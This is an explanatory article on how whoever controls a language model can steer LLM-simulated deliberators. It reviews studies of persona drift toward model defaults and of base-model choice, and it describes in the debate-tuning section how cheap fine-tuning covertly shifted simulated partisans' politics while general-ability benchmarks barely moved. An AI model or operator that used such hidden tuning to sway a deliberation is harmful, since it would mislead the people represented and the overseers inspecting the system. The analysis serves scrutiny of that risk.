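# Control of the underlying model as a way to steer simulated deliberators

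## What are simulated deliberators, and who controls the model beneath them?

A simulated deliberator is a simulated person whose reasoning and conclusions stand in for those of a human being. Some proposals would use simulated deliberators to settle large questions about value by letting them think and argue much faster than living people can. The practical way to produce one today is to have a language model, a program trained to continue text, write what a particular individual, the source person, would say. One model can write the words of everyone in the discussion, so whoever chooses and adjusts this underlying model influences what every participant says. Steering means shaping the conclusions through the model or its surroundings instead of through reasons that the source people would accept.

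### The long reflection, and the wish to run it faster

The most ambitious job for simulated deliberators would be the long reflection, an idea that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill popularized. They argue that once humanity has reduced the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level, it should work out what is of value before starting irreversible projects such as settling space. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted at the start of the blog essay *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord writes that humanity could then "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". The *Long reflection* wiki entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives proposed lengths from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years.

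In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) asked whether humanity could reach a long reflection, whether it could sustain one, and whether doing so would find the best future. The critiques listed in the EA Forum entry include a 2021 post by the economist Robin Hanson whose title calls the long reflection a "crazy bad idea".

Much of the practical difficulty of a ten-thousand-year pause is that hundreds of generations would have to respect it. Faster thinking would help. A brain emulation is a simulation of a particular brain, built from a scan of its structure, and if emulated people thought a thousand times faster than biological ones, they would get through ten thousand years of thought in ten years. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, and whether emulations would resist tampering better than language models is a separate question. Language models already exist and cost little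 to run, which makes them the obvious substitute. But nobody has run a reflection of this kind with them, and the evidence on how they would behave comes from much shorter exercises.

### Language models as representatives

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make an explicit case for letting models speak for absent people. They asked what would make a model a good stand-in for a person in a group decision, and rejected the test of whether it says exactly what the person would say in every situation. That test is too strict in one respect, because many features of what people say don't affect the result, and too lenient in another, because small errors in single utterances can compound once the utterances feed into a discussion.

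They proposed to compare outcomes instead. Let π* be the behaviour of the real participants, π̃ the behaviour of the group after models have replaced some or all of them, τ the decision mechanism (the mediator and the rules), ω the final outcome, and Q the payoff that each participant draws from that outcome. The measure is then

R(π*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π* and τ, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ and τ )

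where E is the expected value and L is some measure of the gap between the two results. A gap of zero means that the substitutes lead, on average, to results worth as much to the participants as those the real people would have reached, whichever of the permitted mechanisms is in use. A model that passes may still differ from its source person in anything the mechanisms ignore.

This test is sensible for a vote on a tax but works poorly for a long reflection on values. The maximum is taken over a chosen set of mechanisms, so the people who design the discussion also decide which differences between a person and a model count. The test also requires knowing Q in advance, whereas the purpose of the reflection is to find out what people should want from the outcome.

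In the experiment behind the proposal, groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on a contested political question. A mediator model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The data came from 1,662 such episodes with 2,290 participants. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned language models, training them further on chosen examples, to write the critiques in place of the people. They simulated only that step, and people still wrote the opinions. When untuned models wrote the critiques, the revised statements scored clearly worse with the participants. With fine-tuned models, the scores fell only slightly or not at all.

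Two details weaken the result. The agreement scores came from a model that predicts approval, and no participant read the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues also noticed that the mediator tended to disregard outlying critiques, so replacing one person changed the outcome little even when the replacement was poor. A mechanism that ignores dissenters will therefore make their substitutes look accurate. In one sample critique, the real participant accepted a mandatory wealth tax but warned that the rich would leave if it were too severe. The larger fine-tuned model kept the warning, while the smaller one produced a bland sentence of agreement with the draft.

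The setup also shows how much of a deliberation one organisation can supply. Models from DeepMind's Chinchilla family generated the questions from 175 handwritten examples (people then filtered the questions), wrote the simulated critiques, mediated the discussion and predicted how far each participant would agree. Another Google model, PaLM 2, judged the texts. This was convenient for research, and nothing suggests that anyone used it to steer the results. In a real decision, though, an organisation that controlled all these steps would have most of the means of influencing the outcome.

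Jarrett and colleagues say their work is for simulation and that they are "not advocating for their deployment as substitutes for human accountability in decision-making". They want to test decision procedures cheaply before real people use them. A later paper, *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), uses game theory to study the same idea.

### How a simulated person is made

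The most detailed example is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), in which Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 American adults and compared each simulation's answers with the real person's. The November 2026 revision uses a current model and documents nearly every stage of the process.

**Pretraining.** A developer gathers a very large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model predicts each next piece of text well. The mix of texts affects whose ways of speaking and arguing the model can reproduce. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic. Outsiders can send it text and read its replies but cannot examine its weights.

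**Fine-tuning.** Developers then train the pretrained model further, usually to make it a helpful and safe assistant. The resulting model has a default position that it takes when it has no particular person to imitate, and simulated people may drift towards it. Most simulation studies use this fine-tuned model as their base model, meaning the starting point for their own work, although some researchers reserve that term for models without instruction training.

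Whoever builds the simulation can also train the model further. Park and colleagues did not do this for their main results, but in a comparison they trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on other participants' records and those participants' answers to the target questions. Its accuracy at predicting the answers of people it had not seen rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. A version trained on demographic facts alone reached only 62.2%. For deliberation, this means that what a tuned model writes for one person depends partly on how strangers answered, so whoever selects those strangers has some influence over what it writes.

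The **persona record** is the information the simulation has about the source person. Participants talked for about two hours with an automated voice interviewer, which followed a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project, a study of life in the United States. The script moves from the participant's life story to work, money, health and politics, and closes with hopes for the next few years and what the person values most. Participants spoke 6,491 words on average. They also answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, completed a personality inventory, and played economic games for real money.

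The interview transcripts are less neutral than they look. OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled when to move on and when to follow up, within time limits the researchers set, and it generated about 82 follow-up questions per interview on top of the 99 scripted ones. A second company's model had therefore already helped determine which parts of participants' lives entered the record. The sample was also skewed: 35.3% of participants were Democrats against a target of 27.0%, and 2.3% had not finished high school against a target of 10.6%.

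For each block of up to four questions, the model received a persona prompt containing the record and an instruction to answer "exactly as this person would, based only on what you can infer about them". It had to pick from the printed options or give a number within a range. When the record included survey answers, the researchers removed those the model had to predict.

**Scaffolding** is everything else around the model: memory, summaries, briefing texts, a moderator, the order of speaking, a stopping rule, the counting of votes. The study used almost none with Claude Opus 5.5. An earlier version also used GPT-4o to produce the simulations, and that weaker model needed more help. It first wrote notes on each participant in the guise of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For every survey question, it then chose which expert's notes to consult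 and reasoned through the options before answering. Each simulation therefore rested partly on the model's professional-sounding opinions about the participant. A long discussion would need far more scaffolding, because its transcript would soon exceed what a model can take in at once and something would have to condense it.

### Who holds each lever

A different party may control each stage. The commissioning body, which orders the deliberation and decides what to do with the result, ranks above the others.

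| Lever | Usual holder | In Park and colleagues | In Jarrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and first fine-tuning | Developer | Anthropic | DeepMind |
| Fine-tuning for the simulation | Tuner | None in the main study; the researchers tuned Qwen3.5-27B for comparison | The researchers |
| Persona record | Data supplier | Recruitment firm Bovitz, a GPT-4o interviewer, Stanford University as keeper of the data | Participants' own written opinions and questionnaires |
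| Persona prompt | Operator | The researchers | The researchers |
| Scaffolding | Operator | Minimal | A 70-billion-parameter mediator model and a fixed order of steps |
| Question and use of the result | Commissioning body | The researchers, using existing surveys | The researchers, with questions from a model |

The operator normally chooses the base model but does not control it as a result. Park and colleagues note as a limitation that their results rest on a single closed model whose behaviour may change between versions. A developer that updates its model could unintentionally alter every simulated person in a running deliberation, even if the operator changes nothing.

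The parties in different columns can also share interests. Three of the researchers behind the study co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, a fourth holds shares in it, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company. The researchers disclose this and say that the design, data collection and first analyses came before either company existed. Google and several industrial and financial firms helped to fund the work. These ties show how the parties might overlap in a larger project, though they don't cast doubt on the study's numbers.

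The people being simulated also have some control, though it is weak. Participants can withdraw their data for 25 years, and they consented only to academic research, so a body that wanted to use simulations of these 1,052 people in a real deliberation would have to ask for their consent again. Withdrawing removes a person's simulation altogether but does not let them correct its conclusions while it is running.

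### How well the simulations matched their source people

Park and colleagues removed 27 General Social Survey items that the interview had asked in nearly the same words, and scored the remaining 150. Participants answered the survey again two weeks later, and the benchmark is their 79.5% agreement with their own earlier answers.

| Method | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
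| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Simulation from a self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given five demographic facts, the model did about as well as a rule that ignores individuals. The long record raised its score by about twelve points, closing most of the gap between the model and the person's own consistency. At list prices, generating 244 answers from one participant's interview simulation cost 72 cents, while participants received $30 for a second session of similar size.

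The source of the correct answers matters more here than their number. For 200 participants, Claude Opus 5.5 read each interview and marked whether the person had stated or implied the answer to each scored item. The same model produced the simulations, so this is not an independent check. Participants had stated the answer outright for 10.5% of items, and had stated or implied it for 41.4%. For the other 58.6%, the model had to rely on its general picture of people and any faint cues in the transcript. Those cues helped, since the interview simulations still beat the demographic ones by five points on these items.

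The record is least complete on social and moral attitudes, which a reflection on values would need most. Participants had stated or implied the answer to 70% of items about facts and behaviours, but to only 24% of items about social and moral attitudes, and they had stated it outright for 1%. So on roughly three in four social and moral questions, the model infers the simulated person's view from an incomplete record. The inference may be good, but these are also the questions where the model's own tendencies can influence the answer most.

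A comparison with a generic simulation, which had no information about any person, shows how much room short profiles leave for the underlying model to shape the answers. Simulations built from demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person they simulated only 61% of the time. When the interview and survey answers were added, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%. This is strong evidence that a rich record makes a simulation more like the individual, so any deliberation that relies on short profiles needs strong justification.

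Claude Opus 5.5 was more accurate than GPT-4o on the survey for every kind of record, by 3.5 to 4.5 points, and the kinds of record fell in the same order of accuracy with both models. For the crowd as a whole, the results were mixed. Given only demographics, GPT-4o kept 94% of the spread in participants' answers and Claude Opus 5.5 kept 70%, so the newer model made people with similar profiles look more alike. In five psychology experiments that the simulations also took part in, interview simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 3.3 with GPT-4o and 5.2 with Claude Opus 5.5. But the rich record corrected the simulated averages better with Claude Opus 5.5, removing half of the demographic simulations' error, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. Changing the model changed the simulated public in several ways, even though the 1,052 records stayed the same. The extra scaffolding around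 GPT-4o may account for some of the difference.

All these figures measure how well a simulation matched a participant's survey answers, not conclusions anyone reached after long thought. The two-week benchmark rewards a simulation for keeping a person's present views, but a long reflection is supposed to change some of those views for good reasons. No record exists of what any of these people would believe after a century of argument. A simulation could match the survey answers accurately and still respond to a new argument quite differently from the real person.

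The economic games show the problem on a small scale, since participants made decisions with money at stake instead of giving opinions. No participant had said in the interview how they would play, and the model found grounds for a guess in only 5.5% of cases. Simulations with the full record missed the real choices by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everybody.

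## Do simulated people drift toward the model's own views?

If simulated people drift toward the underlying model's default position once an argument starts, whoever sets that default influences every conclusion, no matter how carefully someone else wrote the personas.

Researchers measure the **model default** by giving the model a minimal role and asking for its opinion. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), researchers told several models only to be a helpful assistant and had them vote on 47 proposals. Llama3-70B and Qwen-72B each backed 43, which put them closest to the centre-left and liberal groups. Qwen-7B backed 39 and came closest to the Greens. Some of these yes votes may reflect a tendency to agree, so a measured default can include more than the model's opinions.

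### Debates between simulated partisans

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) ran the first causal test of the drift in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They used Mistral 7B, Solar 10.7B and GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers had the model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. The instructions fixed each character's stance on four issues that sharply divided American partisans in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey: gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third debater, the default agent, was told only that it was an American. The debaters spoke in turn. Before the debate and after every full round, the researchers asked each debater to rate how severe the problem was from 0 to 10. They kept the ratings out of the transcript so they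 couldn't affect later speeches. They ran each debate 40 times with different characters and averaged the results.

The default agent hardly moved, and the partisans moved towards it. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the default leaned towards the Democrats, so the Republicans moved far from their starting position. On illegal immigration it favoured neither party, and both partisans drifted to the middle. Most of the movement came in the first round, and there was little after each debater had spoken three times. The partisans' average scores never crossed the default agent's. In Mistral, only the partisan who started further from the default moved.

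In one sample debate, a Republican called Andrew opens by doubting that human activity alone causes climate change and warns that the proposed remedies would cripple the economy. Two rounds later he is open to a balanced solution, though he still calls illegal immigration the more pressing problem.

To test whether the default agent's arguments had caused the shift, the researchers removed it, but the partisans still moved in the same direction. Republicans paired with Republicans also became more moderate, with or without the default agent present. Democrats paired with Democrats drifted towards the default agent's views in a similar way. By contrast, discussion with like-minded people made real Labour and Conservative supporters more polarised in an English experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite for comparison.

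The experiment's most telling result came from the like-minded pairs, which moved towards an opinion that neither debater had been given. If simulated debaters only averaged each other's views, these pairs would have stayed roughly where they were.

### Changing the model and leaving the personas alone

Taubenfeld and colleagues changed Mistral's leanings to test whether they caused the drift. They wrote ten neutral questions about American politics and had the model generate 90 more like them. A simulated partisan then answered each question 20 times, which produced 2,000 training examples without any outside text. Fine-tuning on these answers took under ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. The researchers then reran the debates with the original persona prompts.

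After Republican tuning, all three debaters, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Democratic tuning moved the scores the other way or left them almost unchanged.

The table gives the default agent's rating of racism as a problem at the end of a debate, for several strengths of Republican tuning. It also gives scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense inference, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The rank sets how many extra weights the tuning can adjust.

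| Version of Mistral 7B | Racism rating (0–10) | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 8.4 | 83.6% | 59.0% |
| Tuned, rank 16 | 5.1 | 81.8% | 57.6% |
| Tuned, rank 64 | 4.3 | 81.2% | 56.3% |
| Tuned, rank 128 | 2.5 | 79.7% | 54.3% |
| Tuned, rank 256 | 1.9 | 73.8% | 48.6% |
| Tuned with an added preference stage, rank 8 | 0.4 | 81.4% | 57.0% |

With simple tuning, larger political shifts came with larger losses in general ability, up to about ten points on each test. The preference stage, which trained the model to choose Republican answers over Democratic ones, produced the largest shift but lowered scores by only about two points on each test. Someone who checked only the model's general ability would have had little reason to suspect that its politics had changed.

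The experiment shows that changing the model's weights can change the conclusions of personas whose descriptions stay the same. It is weaker evidence about how this happens, because the tuned model wrote every speech and rating. Tuning may have changed how the model interpreted the persona descriptions from the start, as well as the pull toward its own views during the debate. The scores are also the agents' own ratings, which Taubenfeld and colleagues acknowledge may not fully match what the agents say in conversation.

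### A toy model of the drift

A simple formula shows what is at stake. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the position the persona starts from, d the model default, and w the weight of the persona record, between 0 and 1. The simulated person's view settles at

x = wp + (1 − w)d

Suppose the persona starts at p = 9 on a ten-point scale and this starting view has weight w = 0.5. If the model's default is 3, the view settles at 6. If someone tunes the default to 7 without changing the persona, the view settles at 8. In general, the end point moves by (1 − w) times the change in the default. When w is close to 0, the end point moves from about 3 to about 7 wherever the persona starts.

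This matters most where the record contains nothing on the question. Park and colleagues' interviews, for example, contained nothing on most of the social and moral items. The interviews still improved the simulations on items they did not cover, so w is probably above 0 there.

The drift also shrinks disagreement. Suppose a second persona starts at 1 with the same w. With a default of 3, the two personas end at 6 and 2, so the gap halves from eight points to four. With a default of 7, they end at 8 and 4. The gap is the same, but the average is 6 instead of 4, which would reverse a decision that depends on whether the average exceeds 5. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly assessed how much simulated behaviour varied. Most of those that did reported less variation than among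 real people. A pull towards a shared default would have this effect, but other causes could too.

The formula always puts the end point between p and d, which fits the finding that the partisans' averages never crossed the default in the debates. The default can also lie outside the range of the debaters' views, which would explain why pairs of like-minded Republicans became more moderate. But the formula gives only the end point, so it can't explain why most of the movement came early.

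Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, provide the closest check on both the end point and the timing of the drift. They had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements for five rounds, on subjects from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. They tested six models with every combination of starting opinions on a five-point scale. They then modelled each change of opinion as the sum of pulls towards the partner's view, a fixed point for the topic, agreement regardless of the statement, and, for the second speaker, the first speaker's opening view. Each pull was proportional to the remaining distance to its target and could fade over time.

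The pairs usually converged on one point per topic, mostly after a single round. That point was often close to the opinion the model gave without a persona. In all six models, the pull towards it was the best single explanation of the changes.

A simplified version of their equation gives the toy formula. If two agents influence each other equally, they move closer together but their average stays the same, so only the pull towards d can shift the average. Suppose that pull closes 40% of the gap in the first round, and its strength then falls by a factor of e each round. The fraction of the original gap left after five rounds is w = (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.4/e)(1 − 0.4/e²)(1 − 0.4/e³)(1 − 0.4/e⁴), or about 0.47. With a default of 3, an average that starts at 9 falls to 6.6 after one round and 5.8 after five. About three-quarters of the movement comes in the first round, much as in the partisan debates.

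Brockers and colleagues repeated the tuning test with text written by people. They sorted Telegram messages about climate change by opinion and tuned five versions of the model Mixtral, each on 725 messages at one level of agreement. The fixed point moved with the trained opinion, even in the version trained to reject the scientific consensus. Because the two experiments agree, the effect is hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of text the model had generated itself.

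Two findings from Brockers and colleagues limit the toy model. In one Mixtral variant, agents drifted towards agreeing with both a statement and its negation on some questions, so part of the apparent default there is a tendency to agree. The two most capable models in the study, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, changed their opinions least, and their partner's influence tended to outweigh the default's pull. Brockers and colleagues warn that this partly reflects how small the default's pull was in these models, and that model family or training, not just capability, could explain the difference.

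### Does the drift persist in newer models?

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) partially replicated the partisan debates in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*. They tested Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 on climate change, gun violence, illegal immigration and abortion. A separate model rated each speech, so the scores did not depend on agents reporting their own attitudes. Neutral agents sided with the Democrats more than with the Republicans, and the Republicans tended to shift towards the neutral agents.

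In their like-minded groups, though, agents of the same party hardened their views on some topics over the debate, as people do. These groups all used Llama 3.2, and the researchers also gave agents detailed biographies and focused questions, so the model or the richer set-up could explain the difference. The judge's own leaning may also have affected its ratings, since it was Mistral 7B, the model whose untuned default rated racism at 8.4 out of 10.

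Other researchers have built the model's default view into their equations. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) added a bias term that doesn't depend on the agents' starting opinions, because the standard models of opinion change could not capture this bias. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), Pokharel and Dantu gave each agent a hidden "anchor" that keeps pulling its opinion whatever its neighbours say. They tested the idea on groups of three agents diagnosing diseases from symptoms, and fitted the equations to some runs to predict others.

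With Llama-3.1-70B, the anchor explained 44% of the variation in how opinions changed in unseen runs, compared with about 5% for prediction models without it. With Qwen3-32B it explained 8%, slightly less than the simpler prediction models. With gpt-oss-20b it made the predictions much worse. So only some language models have a stable anchor. A diagnosis also has a correct answer, so an agent that grows more confident than anyone was at the start may simply be reasoning well.

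The most recent test, *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), uses models close to those an operator would choose today. Groups of ten agents, each with a one-sentence persona, discussed subsidies for electric vehicles over 20 rounds. After every round, the researchers used six survey questions to score each agent's opinion from −1 to 1. In a control, the agents answered the survey repeatedly but never saw each other's opinions.

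In one version, five agents were strongly in favour and five strongly against. Without discussion, every agent in all five models stayed on its assigned side. The table shows the results with discussion.

| Model | Agents still on their side after discussion | Average movement without discussion | Average movement with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
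| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.26 | 0.51 |

A firm persona can hold for 20 rounds in some current models, but discussion weakens it in others. Newer and stronger models are not more resistant to this drift, since GPT-4.1, the oldest model in the table, held its positions best.

Milder personas were less stable even without discussion. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues spread ten less committed agents evenly across the scale. Those run by Claude Opus 5 converged, with the standard deviation of their opinions falling from 0.47 to 0.14, while with GPT-4.1 it rose to 0.60. A low w would produce the convergence in Claude Opus 5, but the divergence in GPT-4.1 contradicts the toy model, which only allows personas to move closer together.

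These results are better evidence of how well personas hold than of where agents' opinions move. The researchers did not measure each model's opinion without a persona, so they can't show that the agents moved towards it. Such movement is also hard to distinguish from compromise, because five supporters and five opponents who compromised would end near the middle too. A shared fixed point best described only one of the six models they fitted, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and it no longer did when they changed the topic to a four-day working week. A mixture of other agents' views and the agent's own starting opinion best described three others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

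Conformity is thus a serious rival explanation. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) simulated 341 people from their demographics and personality scores, and showed the simulations the same opinions from others that the real people had seen. They then measured the correlation between each change in belief and the gap between a person's own view and the average view shown. The correlation was about 0.32 for the real people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and significantly so for eight.

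Conformity among simulated people could explain much of the convergence in mixed groups. It does not explain why like-minded Republicans became more moderate in the 2024 debates, or why tuning the model moved everyone in the direction of the tuning. Conformity and a pull toward the model's default views probably both operate, in proportions that vary by model. Conformity gives influence to whoever chooses the participants, while the pull toward the default gives it to whoever trains the model.

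### Starting from real people's positions

Proma and colleagues also compared each simulated person's change of belief with that of the corresponding real person and found only a weak correlation, but their models had to guess where each person started. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, gave models the real starting positions. In their study, 391 people in the United Kingdom gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic, and then gave their views again. The researchers gave six models the same comments, along with each participant's starting position, demographics, personality scores and familiarity with the topic, and asked for the participant's new position to compare with the real one.

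When given the real starting positions, five of the six models showed no detectable bias in either direction. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, whose average error was 0.12 points on a five-point scale. When the models instead had to guess the starting positions from the other information, all six guessed badly, and their positions after reading were significantly biased.

In the toy model, this amounts to supplying p. If the record doesn't contain a person's position, the underlying model has to guess it, and the model's default can then affect the result twice, through the guess and through the drift. Collecting real positions on the questions under discussion removes the guess. It looks more useful than collecting demographics, since leaving out demographic and personality data made no consistent difference in the three models that Pohl and colleagues tested this way.

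This result does not prove that real starting positions stop the drift. Positive and negative errors cancel in the average, and the typical error for an individual ranged from 0.64 points with Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 with Llama-3.3-70B. Differences on particular topics also cancelled out in the total. Many participants kept their original view, so a model could do fairly well by repeating the position it had been given.

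The models also changed their minds differently from people. They moved more often but in smaller steps, and mostly chose the neutral option too often. Their rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no relation to the participants' own rankings. This last result should most trouble anyone who wants simulated people to be persuaded by the reasons that would persuade their source people, because a simulation can reach the right position on average while responding to the wrong arguments.

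Pohl and colleagues tested one step of belief change, but a deliberation has many. They warn of "simulation drift," in which errors may compound because each step after the first round starts from a simulated position instead of a real one. One possible remedy is to keep a record of each agent's belief outside the conversation. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) does this with a setting for each agent that governs how its belief changes, and reports that the setting can be recovered from the agents' conversations. This would make drift easier to control, but it would also let the operator directly choose how stubborn each participant is.

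How much the drift matters for a long reflection depends on whether the pull ever stops. The debates described here lasted between three and 40 rounds. Brockers and colleagues found that changes of opinion quickly shrank to a low level that was still above zero, which they attribute to noise. But if a persistent pull closed only 1% of the remaining gap between the persona's view and the model's each round, it would close about 5% of the gap after five rounds, which would be easy to miss in a short experiment. After 300 rounds it would close 95%, and the persona's starting position would have almost no influence left.

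## How much does the conclusion depend on which base model is chosen?

An operator can influence simulated deliberators without altering a model by choosing among existing ones, which differ in their defaults, in how firmly they hold a persona and in how they respond to arguments. The choice looks like an ordinary technical step because every simulation needs a model, and an inspector who examined the weights, the persona records and the rules of discussion would find nothing wrong. How much influence the choice gives depends on how much the models' conclusions differ when everything else stays the same.

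### One citizens' panel, six models

In 2017 a citizens' panel in South Korea considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed people before they received any information, after they studied the materials, and after a three-day session. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built 498 simulated panellists from records of the first survey, giving each one a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated panellists read a short summary of each side's case and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The researchers repeated the exercise with six models.

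The table gives the share who favoured resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| Panel | Before any information | After reading both sides | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
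| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

At the start, the models were up to 60 points apart. Three produced a majority for resuming and three a majority for halting, so an operator who counted votes at that point could have gotten either decision by choosing the model. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because repeating the first survey moved a model's overall share by less than five points, even though asking the same question again changed between 5% and 30% of individual answers, depending on the model.

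Deliberation then reduced the differences between models to about 18 points and left all six with a majority for halting, which the real panel had rejected. The models' average support for resuming fell from 55%, close to the real figure, to 41%. After the debate, an operator choosing among the six could still change the size of the majority for halting, but not the outcome.

This common movement came largely from the models, because simulated panellists who saw only their own earlier speeches ended within nine points of those who debated. The summaries Jang and colleagues wrote for the study may also have contributed, since support for resuming fell in five of the six models as soon as the simulated panellists had read them. The simulation also left out the experts whom the real panel heard and could question.

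*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) reports another bias that switching models might not remove. Shao gave simulated groups the starting answers of 100 real groups that had worked on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. After correction for how people and agents took part, the simulated groups reached full agreement more often than the real ones, by 34 percentage points in the model's ordinary chat mode and 44 points in its reasoning mode.

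Jang and colleagues also put eight policy questions to 640 simulated Koreans without any discussion. The majority depended on the model for three of the questions. When asked how to support housing for families, every simulated person run by GPT-6-luna preferred looser income limits for home loans, but only 16% of those run by Qwen-3.8-flash did. In the human survey, 53% did. On the other five questions, all six models gave the same majority, but on two of those it was the opposite of the human one.

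### The same briefing, opposite changes of mind

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested how simulated people respond to new information. They used America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters answered a survey, received balanced briefing materials, discussed the issues and answered the survey again. Each simulated voter had the party and twelve other demographic attributes of a real participant. The model answered each question twice, the second time with the briefing but without seeing its first answer.

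Participants answered five questions about their views of people in the opposing party, such as whether those people were thinking clearly. The table gives the average change on a scale from 0 to 10, where a positive number is meant to indicate more hostility.

| Participants | Number of people | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 526 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 |
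| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |

An operator using GPT-5.1 would conclude that balanced information makes partisans more hostile. One using Gemini, Claude or Llama would conclude that it makes them much less hostile, and one using DeepSeek would conclude that it has no effect. All five models are older than those an operator would pick in late 2026.

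The sizes of these changes are less reliable than their directions. One of the five items asks whether the other side has good reasons for its views, so a higher score means more goodwill, but the published average counts it as more hostility. Reversing that item gives changes of about −0.62 for the real voters, −1.31 for Gemini and +0.53 for GPT-5.1. Wali and Tayyab report that Gemini, Claude and Llama exaggerated the human change by a factor of five to seven, but after this correction Gemini's change is only about twice the human one. They print item-by-item results only for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, so the size of Claude's and Llama's exaggeration is uncertain.

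The wording of the items mattered too. The original survey said "those people" and left participants to infer the opposing party. When the researchers named the party and excluded independents, GPT-5.1 moved by +0.24 and Gemini by −0.34. The models still moved in opposite directions, but the gap between them fell from 1.86 points to 0.58.

Another variant replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Simulated voters run by GPT-5.1 and by Gemini both moved by −0.75, so some of the change had nothing to do with the arguments. The two models differed only when the text was political.

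The study is a preprint that covers a single American event. The real voters also took part in moderated discussions and heard competing experts, so the change in their views is an imperfect target for a model that only read a text. This doesn't affect the comparison between models, which all received the same material.

The effect of the base model is less clear on the 47 policy questions. GPT-5.1's average change differed from the human average by only 0.04 points. Gemini's differed by 0.28, on fewer questions and with a weaker statistical test. But averages can hide changes that cancel out, and GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from real voters on 12 of the 47 questions. The choice of model seems to matter most for attitudes towards other groups of people, which would be hard to avoid in a reflection on values.

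### What a nine per cent effect means

These comparisons changed the model and kept the rest fixed. To see how the model's influence compares with that of other design choices, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, ran 595 simulated social networks and varied seven things at random. Besides the base model, these were:

- the number of agents, from 64 to 4,096;
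- the shape of the network;
- whether like-minded agents started close together;
- whether agents could see their own survey answers;
- whether a biased news account was present;
- the mix of personalities in the population.

The four models were small, with four to eight billion parameters each, and the researchers fine-tuned all of them on social media posts. They also ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only one that had already received instruction training, without the social media fine-tuning.

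The main outcome was the change in consensus, where consensus is the share of agents who hold the most popular opinion. For each design choice, the researchers calculated

η² = (variation between the averages of the groups) / (total variation across all runs)

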